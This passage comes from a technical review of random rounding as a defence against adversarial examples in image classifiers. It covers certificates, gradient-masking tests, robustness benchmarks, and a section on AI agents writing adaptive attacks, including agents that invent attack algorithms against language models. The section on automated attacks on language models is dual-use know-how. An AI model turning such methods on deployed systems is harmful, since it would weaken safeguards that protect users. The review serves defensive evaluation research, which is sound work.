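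Dong and Mao also say that their defences have higher certified accuracy than the original, but they report no figures for it. They estimated the KL divergence between clean images and particular attacked versions, whereas a certificate requires an upper bound on the divergence for every change within the budget. They made the estimates by fitting a statistical model to random samples, and they acknowledge that the results were highly sensitive to one of the model's settings.

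Zhang and Liang's proof would give a certificate here, but a very weak one. With Dong and Mao's noise of 4/255, it could cover changes of at most 0.07/255 for patches that don't overlap. For overlapping patches the limit is about 0.02/255, because each pixel appears in up to 16 patches, each with its own noise, and together they reveal more about its value.

### Randomized smoothing with integers

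The vote over noisy copies in randomized smoothing has a stronger certificate. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the vote can't change as long as the Euclidean length of the attacker's change is less than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a lower bound, above one half, on the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. If p is 0.9, the limit is 1.28σ. With the same noise and a margin of 0.8, Zhang and Liang's method gives a limit of only 0.8σ.

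Ordinary smoothing uses floating-point arithmetic, which some small devices lack. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) presents a version that uses only integers. It draws noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each whole number k a probability proportional to exp(−k²/(2σ²)). An attacker who must also submit whole-number pixel values can shift this distribution only by whole steps, so its shape stays the same and a proof like the one for continuous noise still works.

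Lin, Lou and colleagues argue that rounding ordinary Gaussian noise in advance would invalidate the proof, because the rounding error is hard to account for. This doesn't seem right. If a pixel is already a whole number, adding rounded noise gives the same result as adding the noise and then rounding, so the rounding can be treated as part of the network and the ordinary certificate still applies. Their stronger argument is speed. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies took 55.8 seconds on a desktop processor, compared with 194.4 seconds for the full-precision version.

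The table gives certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at three Euclidean distances.

| Noise σ | Network and noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Full precision, continuous | 62 | 44 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 8-bit, discrete | 61 | 42 | 26 |
| 0.25 | 8-bit, continuous | 59 | 42 | 23 |
| 1.00 | Full precision, continuous | 39 | 33 | 28 |
| 1.00 | 8-bit, discrete | 35 | 28 | 23 |
| 1.00 | 8-bit, continuous | 19 | 14 | 12 |

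The integer version loses little at low noise and up to five points at high noise. Changing every value by about 2.3/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.5. This is far more than the certificates for rounding cover, but well short of changing every value by 8/255, which gives a distance of 1.74.

Stochastic rounding can't have a general certificate of this kind, because it adds no noise to a pixel value that is exactly on a level. Suppose an image contains only pure black and white, and an attacker spreads a change of length 0.25 evenly over all 3,072 values. With Δ = 0.5, about 28 values on average round to mid-grey, which never happens with the clean image. A network's answer could depend on whether any mid-grey is present, so no proof that covers every network can rule out a change of answer.

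The same problem affects a more general theorem. In *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) prove guarantees for a broad class of noise distributions added at any layer. Unlike those of randomized smoothing, these guarantees apply to the noisy network itself, not to a vote over its answers. The proof uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. For Gaussian noise, the KL divergence is at most s²/(2σ²), where s is the most that an attack can change the values entering that layer. For stochastic rounding, the divergence can be infinite, because an attacked pixel can be rounded to a level that the clean pixel is never rounded to.

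### Can a random classifier beat every deterministic one?

Certificates guarantee a minimum level of robustness for a given defence. A broader question is whether randomness can achieve anything that a deterministic classifier can't. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, show that choosing at random among several networks helps most when an attacker can fool each one but needs a different change to the input for each. They compare this to the game of matching pennies, where a player who always makes the same choice is easy to beat.

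An example is the earlier pair of networks, whose leads for the correct class are 1 − 20a − 20b and 1 + 20a − 20b. The attacker can fool either network but never both at once, so a random choice between them is right half the time.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that

robust error of the random choice = average robust error of the networks − average matching-penny gap

For each image, the gap is the share of networks that the attacker can fool separately minus the largest share that a single change can fool. In the example, this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The gap is never negative, so a random choice is never worse than the average of its networks, but it beats the best network only if the gap is larger than the difference between the average network and the best one.

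A deterministic network that averages the two leads does better still. Its lead is 1 − 20b, which never falls below 0.37, so it is always right on this image. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any random two-class classifier, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust.

Suppose a random classifier chooses class A with probability h(x), and an attack on an image of class A can lower this probability to 0.7 but no lower. The random classifier is then wrong 30% of the time. A deterministic classifier that chooses A whenever h(x) is above a threshold t is fooled only if t is 0.7 or higher, which is true of 30% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The same holds for every image of either class, so the average robust error over all thresholds equals that of the random classifier, and at least one threshold must do as well or better. That threshold may not be 0.5, the one a majority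 vote uses, so a majority vote can still be worse than a single random draw.

This seems to contradict *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020), which proves that a random choice between two classifiers can outperform any deterministic one. But in that paper, the attacker's score is reduced by a penalty for each image changed. Suppose the penalty is 0.2. If attacks on a random classifier succeed half the time, the attacker gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per image. If a deterministic classifier is vulnerable on half of the images, the attacker changes only those and gains 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4 per image overall. Randomness helps because the penalty also applies to attempts that fail. Robust accuracy, as researchers normally measure it, includes no such penalty.

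Pinot and colleagues also tested a random choice between two networks on CIFAR-10. It kept 55% accuracy under 100-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. But they offer no certificate. Their attack also used the average over both networks, and Dbouk and Shanbhag found that another attack using such an average was too weak against a similar defence.

With three or more classes, randomness can help even without a penalty. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs datasets where randomness substantially lowers the best achievable robust error.

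In a simple case, three equally common images belong to different classes. An attacker can turn any two of them into the same picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give each shared picture one label, so it can protect at most one of the three images, and its robust error is at least 2/3. A classifier that instead picks between the two possible labels with equal probability has a robust error of 1/2.

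This advantage depends on an attacker being able to make images of different classes identical. With a budget of 8/255, two such images would have to differ by no more than 16/255 at every pixel, which must be rare for clear photographs. If no two images of different classes are that close, a perfectly robust deterministic classifier exists in principle, though possibly nobody knows how to train it.

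These results give little reason to expect random rounding itself to protect a network. Each draw uses the same network with slightly different input or weights, so a change that fools the network on one draw will probably fool it on many others. Däubener and Fischer's experiments on other random networks are consistent with this, since averaging more of the defender's draws barely changed accuracy under attack. Rounding may still help by producing a smoother average classifier, but a defender can use that average without making the final answer random.

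*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a general way to do this. The defender fixes a set of random draws in advance and always takes a majority vote over them, so the same image always gets the same answer. With enough draws, the resulting classifier is very likely to be nearly as robust as the random one. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of changes the attacker can choose from. For an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, there are 17³⁰⁷² possible changes, whose natural logarithm is about 8,700. The defender may therefore need thousands of runs for each prediction, compared with 128 for Levine and Feizi's method at a spacing of 128/255.

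## Which tests separate real robustness from gradient masking?

The certificates for random rounding cover only perturbations far smaller than the usual budget of 8/255. Evidence of robustness at that budget has to come from attacks, so a good evaluation must show that the attack was not too weak. It must also show that the gain came from random rounding itself and not from something introduced alongside it.

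A suitable test might take a CIFAR-10 network with quantization levels at 0, 0.5 and 1, redraw the rounding on every forward pass, and attack all 10,000 test images. An accuracy near 50% would then have a standard error of 0.5 points. Using only 1,000 images would raise it to 1.6 points, too large to confirm a gain of one or two points.

### Four control networks

The tester should train four other networks with the same architecture and compare each with the defended one.

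| Control | What it means if the control is just as robust |
|---|---|
| No rounding | The defence adds nothing |
| Rounding to the nearest level | The coarse levels earn the gain, not the randomness |
| Gaussian noise of equal variance | Other noise works as well as rounding |
| Random rounding in training only | Training earns the gain, and randomness at test time adds nothing |

For evenly spread pixel values and Δ = 0.5, Gaussian noise in the control needs a standard deviation of about 0.20 to match the rounding noise. But rounding adds more noise to some pixels than to others, so a stricter control gives each pixel its own variance of p(1 − p)Δ². The standard deviation is then 0.245 for a pixel of 0.30 and zero for a pixel of 0.50. With this control, the two networks differ only in the shape of the noise. The tester shouldn't clip noisy values to the range 0 to 1, because clipping would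 remove some of the noise.

The fourth control can give a misleading result if the network was trained only on coarsely rounded images and fails on ordinary ones. Its clean accuracy on ordinary images will show whether it does.

Zhang and Liang ran versions of the first three controls for randomized discretization. The fourth doesn't apply to their method, which needs no retraining.

Clean accuracy matters for the other comparisons too, because a defender can usually gain some robustness by giving up accuracy. Testing each method at several strengths shows which is more robust at the same clean accuracy.

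### More draws and more steps

An attack averages over enough random draws when adding more no longer lowers the model's accuracy. *DRIFT* (ICLR 2026) reports an attack that hasn't reached that point. Its defence passes each image through one of four small learned filters, chosen at random. The table gives the defence's accuracy (%) on ImageNet with a vision transformer for different numbers of EOT draws per step.

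| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0 | 77.2 | 76.1 |
| 4/255 | 57.6 | 44.4 | 38.6 |
| 8/255 | 37.5 | 24.8 | 18.5 |

Publishing this table is good practice, but the main results in *DRIFT* use only five draws. At 4/255, accuracy fell another 19 points between five and 20 draws and was still falling at 20.

With four filters, the attacker can compute the exact average from four gradients, one per filter, without random draws. Five random draws take more computation and, if all four filters are equally likely, miss at least one of them 77% of the time.

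*DRIFT* also reports higher accuracy under BPDA with EOT than under EOT alone (60.2% against 53.8% for one network), and emphasizes the higher figure in its text. The filters are differentiable, so BPDA only replaces a correct gradient with a worse one. The lowest accuracy under any attack is the figure to quote.

Random rounding of pixels has far too many outcomes to average exactly, so the tester has to increase the number of draws and the number of steps until accuracy levels off. An attacker limited to 1,000 gradients per image could take 1,000 steps with one draw each, 100 steps with ten draws, or ten steps with 100 draws. Gao and colleagues found that 100 steps with ten draws worked better than 1,000 steps with one draw against heavy noise, but the best split may differ for another defence, and each split needs its own step size. The tester can take the lowest accuracy from any split,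 double the total number of gradients, and repeat until the change is smaller than the standard error.

### When the gradient is wrong on every draw

Averaging more draws can't correct a gradient that is wrong on every draw. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.5 when a pixel rounds to 0 and 0.8 when it rounds to 0.5, but the slope of that probability is −0.2 at both levels. The straight-through estimator then gives −0.2 on every draw. The true slope of the expected classifier is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6, so the attacker moves the pixel the wrong way.

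The tester can estimate the true slope from the network's outputs alone. For each draw, multiply the output by

1/(pΔ) if the pixel rounded up, or −1/((1 − p)Δ) if it rounded down

and average the results. The probabilities cancel, which leaves the slope of the expected classifier. In the earlier two-pixel network, pixel A rounds up with probability 0.6, so the factors are 3.33 and −5. Averaging over the four possible roundings gives −0.24, the correct slope.

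The same draws can be used for every pixel, but the estimates are noisy. For a pixel halfway between two levels, the factors are 4 and −4. If the output varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the tester subtracts the mean first, each draw gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 1.2. For a slope of 0.01, it would take about 14,000 draws to reduce the noise to the size of the slope. When a pixel is close to a level, one of the factors becomes very large and the estimate gets noisier.

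A check that needs less computation tests only the direction of the attack's step. The tester runs the network several thousand times before and after one attack step and compares the average outputs. With the same noise, about 7,000 runs at each point are enough to measure a change of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005. If the true class's probability doesn't fall, the straight-through gradient is a poor guide, and the attack needs a different substitute for the rounding or a search that uses only the network's outputs.

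*DRIFT* checks its gradients by comparing computed and measured slopes along random directions. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for this network, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. The median gradient length was 1.67, so the typical slope along a random direction of length 1 would be only about 0.004. The median difference between the computed and measured slopes was 0.005 to 0.008, which is larger than that typical slope, so the check provides no evidence that the gradients are accurate.

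### Attacks that don't use the defence's gradients

Transfer attacks can also reveal that a white-box attack is failing. One set of adversarial examples should come from a deterministic copy of the network, which has the same weights but rounds to the nearest level. Another should come from a separately trained network with the same random rounding, with the attacker averaging over its random draws. If either set causes more errors than the white-box attack, the white-box attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

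The second twin matters because transfer attacks fail easily when the attacker has prepared for a different defence, as they did against Liu and colleagues' spiking network.

Some recent work still assumes an attacker who doesn't take the defence into account. In *MOAT*, Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) protect vision transformers that save computation by skipping unimportant parts of an image. The attack changes the image so that the network skips less. The defence resizes the image at random, smooths it and applies JPEG compression, which cut the attack's success from 60.6% to 7.5% on one network. But Goyal and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and how it skips parts of the image, but not the preprocessing. They also count it as an advantage that JPEG compression isn't differentiable, although BPDA can get round this.

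Gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack are useful for the same reason as transfer attacks. Against random rounding, they should average the results of repeated queries. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, averaging made Square Attack much stronger against input noise. A gradient-free attack that beats the white-box attack reveals a problem, but a failed one is weak evidence of robustness because searching without gradients is much harder.

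Finally, a very large budget should drive accuracy to zero. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image mid-grey. The network then receives the same input each time, so it can be right on at most 10% of a balanced ten-class test set. If accuracy is above 10% at this budget, the attack has done worse than turning the images grey, which requires no knowledge of the network.

### Planting adversarial examples

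Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose testing the attack on a network that certainly has adversarial examples. For each clean image, the test works as follows:

1. Sample many slightly changed copies of the image from well inside the budget, and one or more from its edge.
2. Run all of them through the network up to its last layer.
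3. Train a new last layer to put the clean image and the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in another. Skip the image if no such layer separates them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network.

Every edge copy is now an adversarial example for the clean image. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack, because if random guessing can pass the test, passing it is weak evidence that the attack works.

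Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. In one case, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of images because a coding error let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. After they corrected the error and increased the attack's steps from 20 to 75, it passed the test perfectly and cut the defence's accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

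Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack pushed images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, which sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the modified network always classifies the clean image correctly.

The test would need to be adapted for random rounding, because the same image produces different features on every draw. One option is to train the new last layer on many draws of each copy and require it to separate the classes on average. The attack would then have to change the average answer with the rounding still on.

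### Signs that an attack is failing

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) define six measurable signs of problems to look for while an attack runs, and suggest a remedy for each.

| Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
| The loss varies by 10% or more among points within 0.001 of the image | Use EOT |
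| The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a different image | Keep the best image |
| The last ten steps still contribute at least 1% of the total progress | Take more or larger steps |
| The result fools a substitute model but not the real defence | Attack every part of the defence |
| The attack fails even without a limit on the budget | Change the loss |

Seven defences were tested this way, using 100 images for each. One of them, which transforms images at random, had 32% accuracy in its original evaluation. APGD lowered this to 12%, but the loss was still unstable from one point to the next. With EOT, more steps and a rule to keep the best image, accuracy fell to zero.

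Stochastic rounding would set off the second warning on any single draw, because the loss changes even if the image doesn't. Testers can instead check the loss averaged over several draws. If the standard deviation of the loss across draws is half its mean, two averages of m draws differ by about 0.56/√m of the mean, so it takes 32 draws to bring the difference below 10%. But a stable loss doesn't guarantee a useful gradient. If the standard deviation of each pixel's gradient is ten times its mean, averaging 32 draws gives the right sign only about 71% of the time.

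The advice to keep the best image also needs changing for a random network. Suppose an attack tries 100 images once each, and each image fools the network on 5% of draws. At least one will almost certainly succeed, but the saved image will still fool the network on only 5% of new draws. It is better to save several promising images, run each many times with fresh draws, and keep the one with the highest average loss. The tester should then measure accuracy on a further set of draws, so that a lucky choice doesn't count as a success.

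The last warning in the table can also appear for networks that seem genuinely robust. Pintor and colleagues attacked six published robust networks with no limit on perturbation size, and APGD failed on at least two of the ten images tried for each network. They conclude that the robustness figures for these networks are unreliable. The failures show that the attack can get stuck, but it may get stuck far from the original image and still work well within 8/255.

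### Votes and retries

A random network doesn't simply get an attacked image right or wrong. If it misclassifies an image on a share q of draws, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.2 and ten tries, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The table compares a network that answers from a single draw with one that takes a majority vote over 11 draws. All figures are percentages.

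| Draws that are wrong | Single draw, ten tries | Vote, one try | Vote, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 20 | 89 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 40 | 99 | 25 | 94 |
| 60 | over 99.9 | 75 | over 99.9 |

Voting protects images that the network usually classifies correctly, even if the attacker can retry, but it makes things worse for images that the network usually misclassifies.

Average accuracy alone doesn't show how much retries would help an attacker. One network with 80% single-draw accuracy might always misclassify the same 20% of images, while another misclassifies each image on 20% of draws. If the attacker gets ten tries per image, the first still has 80% accuracy and the second has about 11%.

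An evaluation should state how many tries the attacker gets and report accuracy for single draws, averaged probabilities and majority votes, each under an attack designed for that rule. It should also report how much each figure varies between repeated runs and how the errors are spread across images. Clean accuracy should be reported the same way, because an unattacked image that the network misclassifies on 5% of draws has a 40% chance of being misclassified at least once in ten tries.

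### How robust are adversarially trained networks now?

Random rounding also has to compete with adversarial training, the standard alternative. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures networks' robustness with AutoAttack. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack consists of two versions of APGD, Square Attack, and an attack that looks for the nearest misclassified image. AutoAttack's creators reassessed more than 50 defended models and found that the original evaluations had often overestimated robustness by more than ten points, according to *Auto-ART* (2026).

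Bunzel (2026) compiles the leaderboard's results in *VanillaBench*. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most robust of 98 networks has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. The averages across the networks are 53.44% and 87.49%. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the best result was barely above 70%. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* traces the rise from 44%, for Mądry and colleagues' network, to 71% about six years later.

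Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel estimates that these CIFAR-10 networks score on average 7.6 points lower than ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

The top network uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies an adversarially trained network by replacing internal values close to their average with the average itself. Like rounding, this removes small variations and leaves parts of the function flat. It raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 76.36% to 78.21%. Flat regions can cause an attack to miss adversarial examples, so this gain needs the same checks as one from rounding.

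That network's accuracy is about three points higher under 50-step PGD than under AutoAttack, although it involves no randomness. The choice of loss can matter about as much. Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked another leading network with 100 steps of APGD and measured 73.48% accuracy with the standard loss, 71.61% with one based on the differences between logits, and 70.73% when the attack targeted specific wrong classes. So a result for random rounding under plain PGD isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard, even if the attack averages over enough draws.

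Liu and colleagues' best result for a CIFAR-10 VGG-11 with random rounding and adversarial training was 24.05% at 8/255, less than half the leaderboard's average. Their spiking networks differ in design from those on the leaderboard, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. A more direct test would be to add random rounding to a leading network and retrain it with an attack that averages over the random draws.

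Comparing random defences only with each other can't separate real robustness from gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness via Deformable Convolution with Stochasticity* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) claims in its abstract that a network with a randomly changing structure is the most robust random defence. If noisy gradients inflate the results of all these defences, the top-ranked defence may just be disrupting the attack most.

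Adversarial training doesn't guarantee a fair test either. *Auto-ART* cites evidence that TRADES, a popular version of it, can mask gradients with some settings.

### Attacks written by AI agents

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill and time, so researchers have tried to automate it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave AI agents the code for 75 defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples for 1,000 images per defence. Fifty-one of the defences used researchers' original code or other real implementations, and 24 were tidy versions written as teaching exercises. The agents had to run the defended network, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and then extend the attack to PGD. Carlini and colleagues counted a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its clean accuracy.

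The most successful model on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run and made 22 of them differentiable. It completed an FGSM attack on 13 and a PGD attack on 11. In one case, its code for a non-differentiable step returned the sum of the input pixels as the gradient, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. The agents also failed at the first task, getting the defence to run, on some randomised defences. They wrote correct code but didn't recognize that it was correct because the outputs changed from run to run.

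The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that a group of agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the teaching versions. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones. Current models are much more capable, so these rates are probably out of date.

*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented attack algorithms for language models. These algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It argues that automated research of this kind should be the minimum standard for testing a defence.

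Searching for attacks with an agent would suit random rounding well. The agent could try different losses, step sizes, numbers of random draws and stand-ins for the rounding, and the tester could check any success by running the resulting images with fresh draws. A failed search is much weaker evidence because the agent may have made a mistake that a person would have noticed, so the tester should also check that its attack can find planted adversarial examples.

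### Which results would favour random rounding?

The strongest result would be a robustness gain over all four controls at the same clean accuracy, measured once extra draws and steps no longer help the attack. The gain should also remain when the defender averages over many draws, because a gain seen only with single draws may depend on the attacker being unable to retry. The gain over Gaussian noise matters most for showing that rounding in particular helps.

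Random rounding would look much weaker if its advantage shrank steadily as the attacker averaged more gradients, or if transferred examples did more damage than the white-box attack. It would be a more useful negative result if the network that used rounding only in training performed equally well, because that would suggest the defender could keep the benefit and drop the randomness after training.

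A defence could pass every test here and still be vulnerable. Planted adversarial examples may be easier to find than natural ones, and Pintor and colleagues say that a stronger attack may exist even when none of their warning signs appears. Only a certificate covers attacks that nobody has tried. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports both certificates and results under strong attacks for a random defence, which is better than reporting either alone. But the certificates cover changes up to a given Euclidean length, while the attacks limit the change to each pixel, so the two results don't give lower and upper bounds on the same quantity.

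Researchers who publish their code and trained weights make it easier for others to find what they missed, as Dong and colleagues did for random precision.
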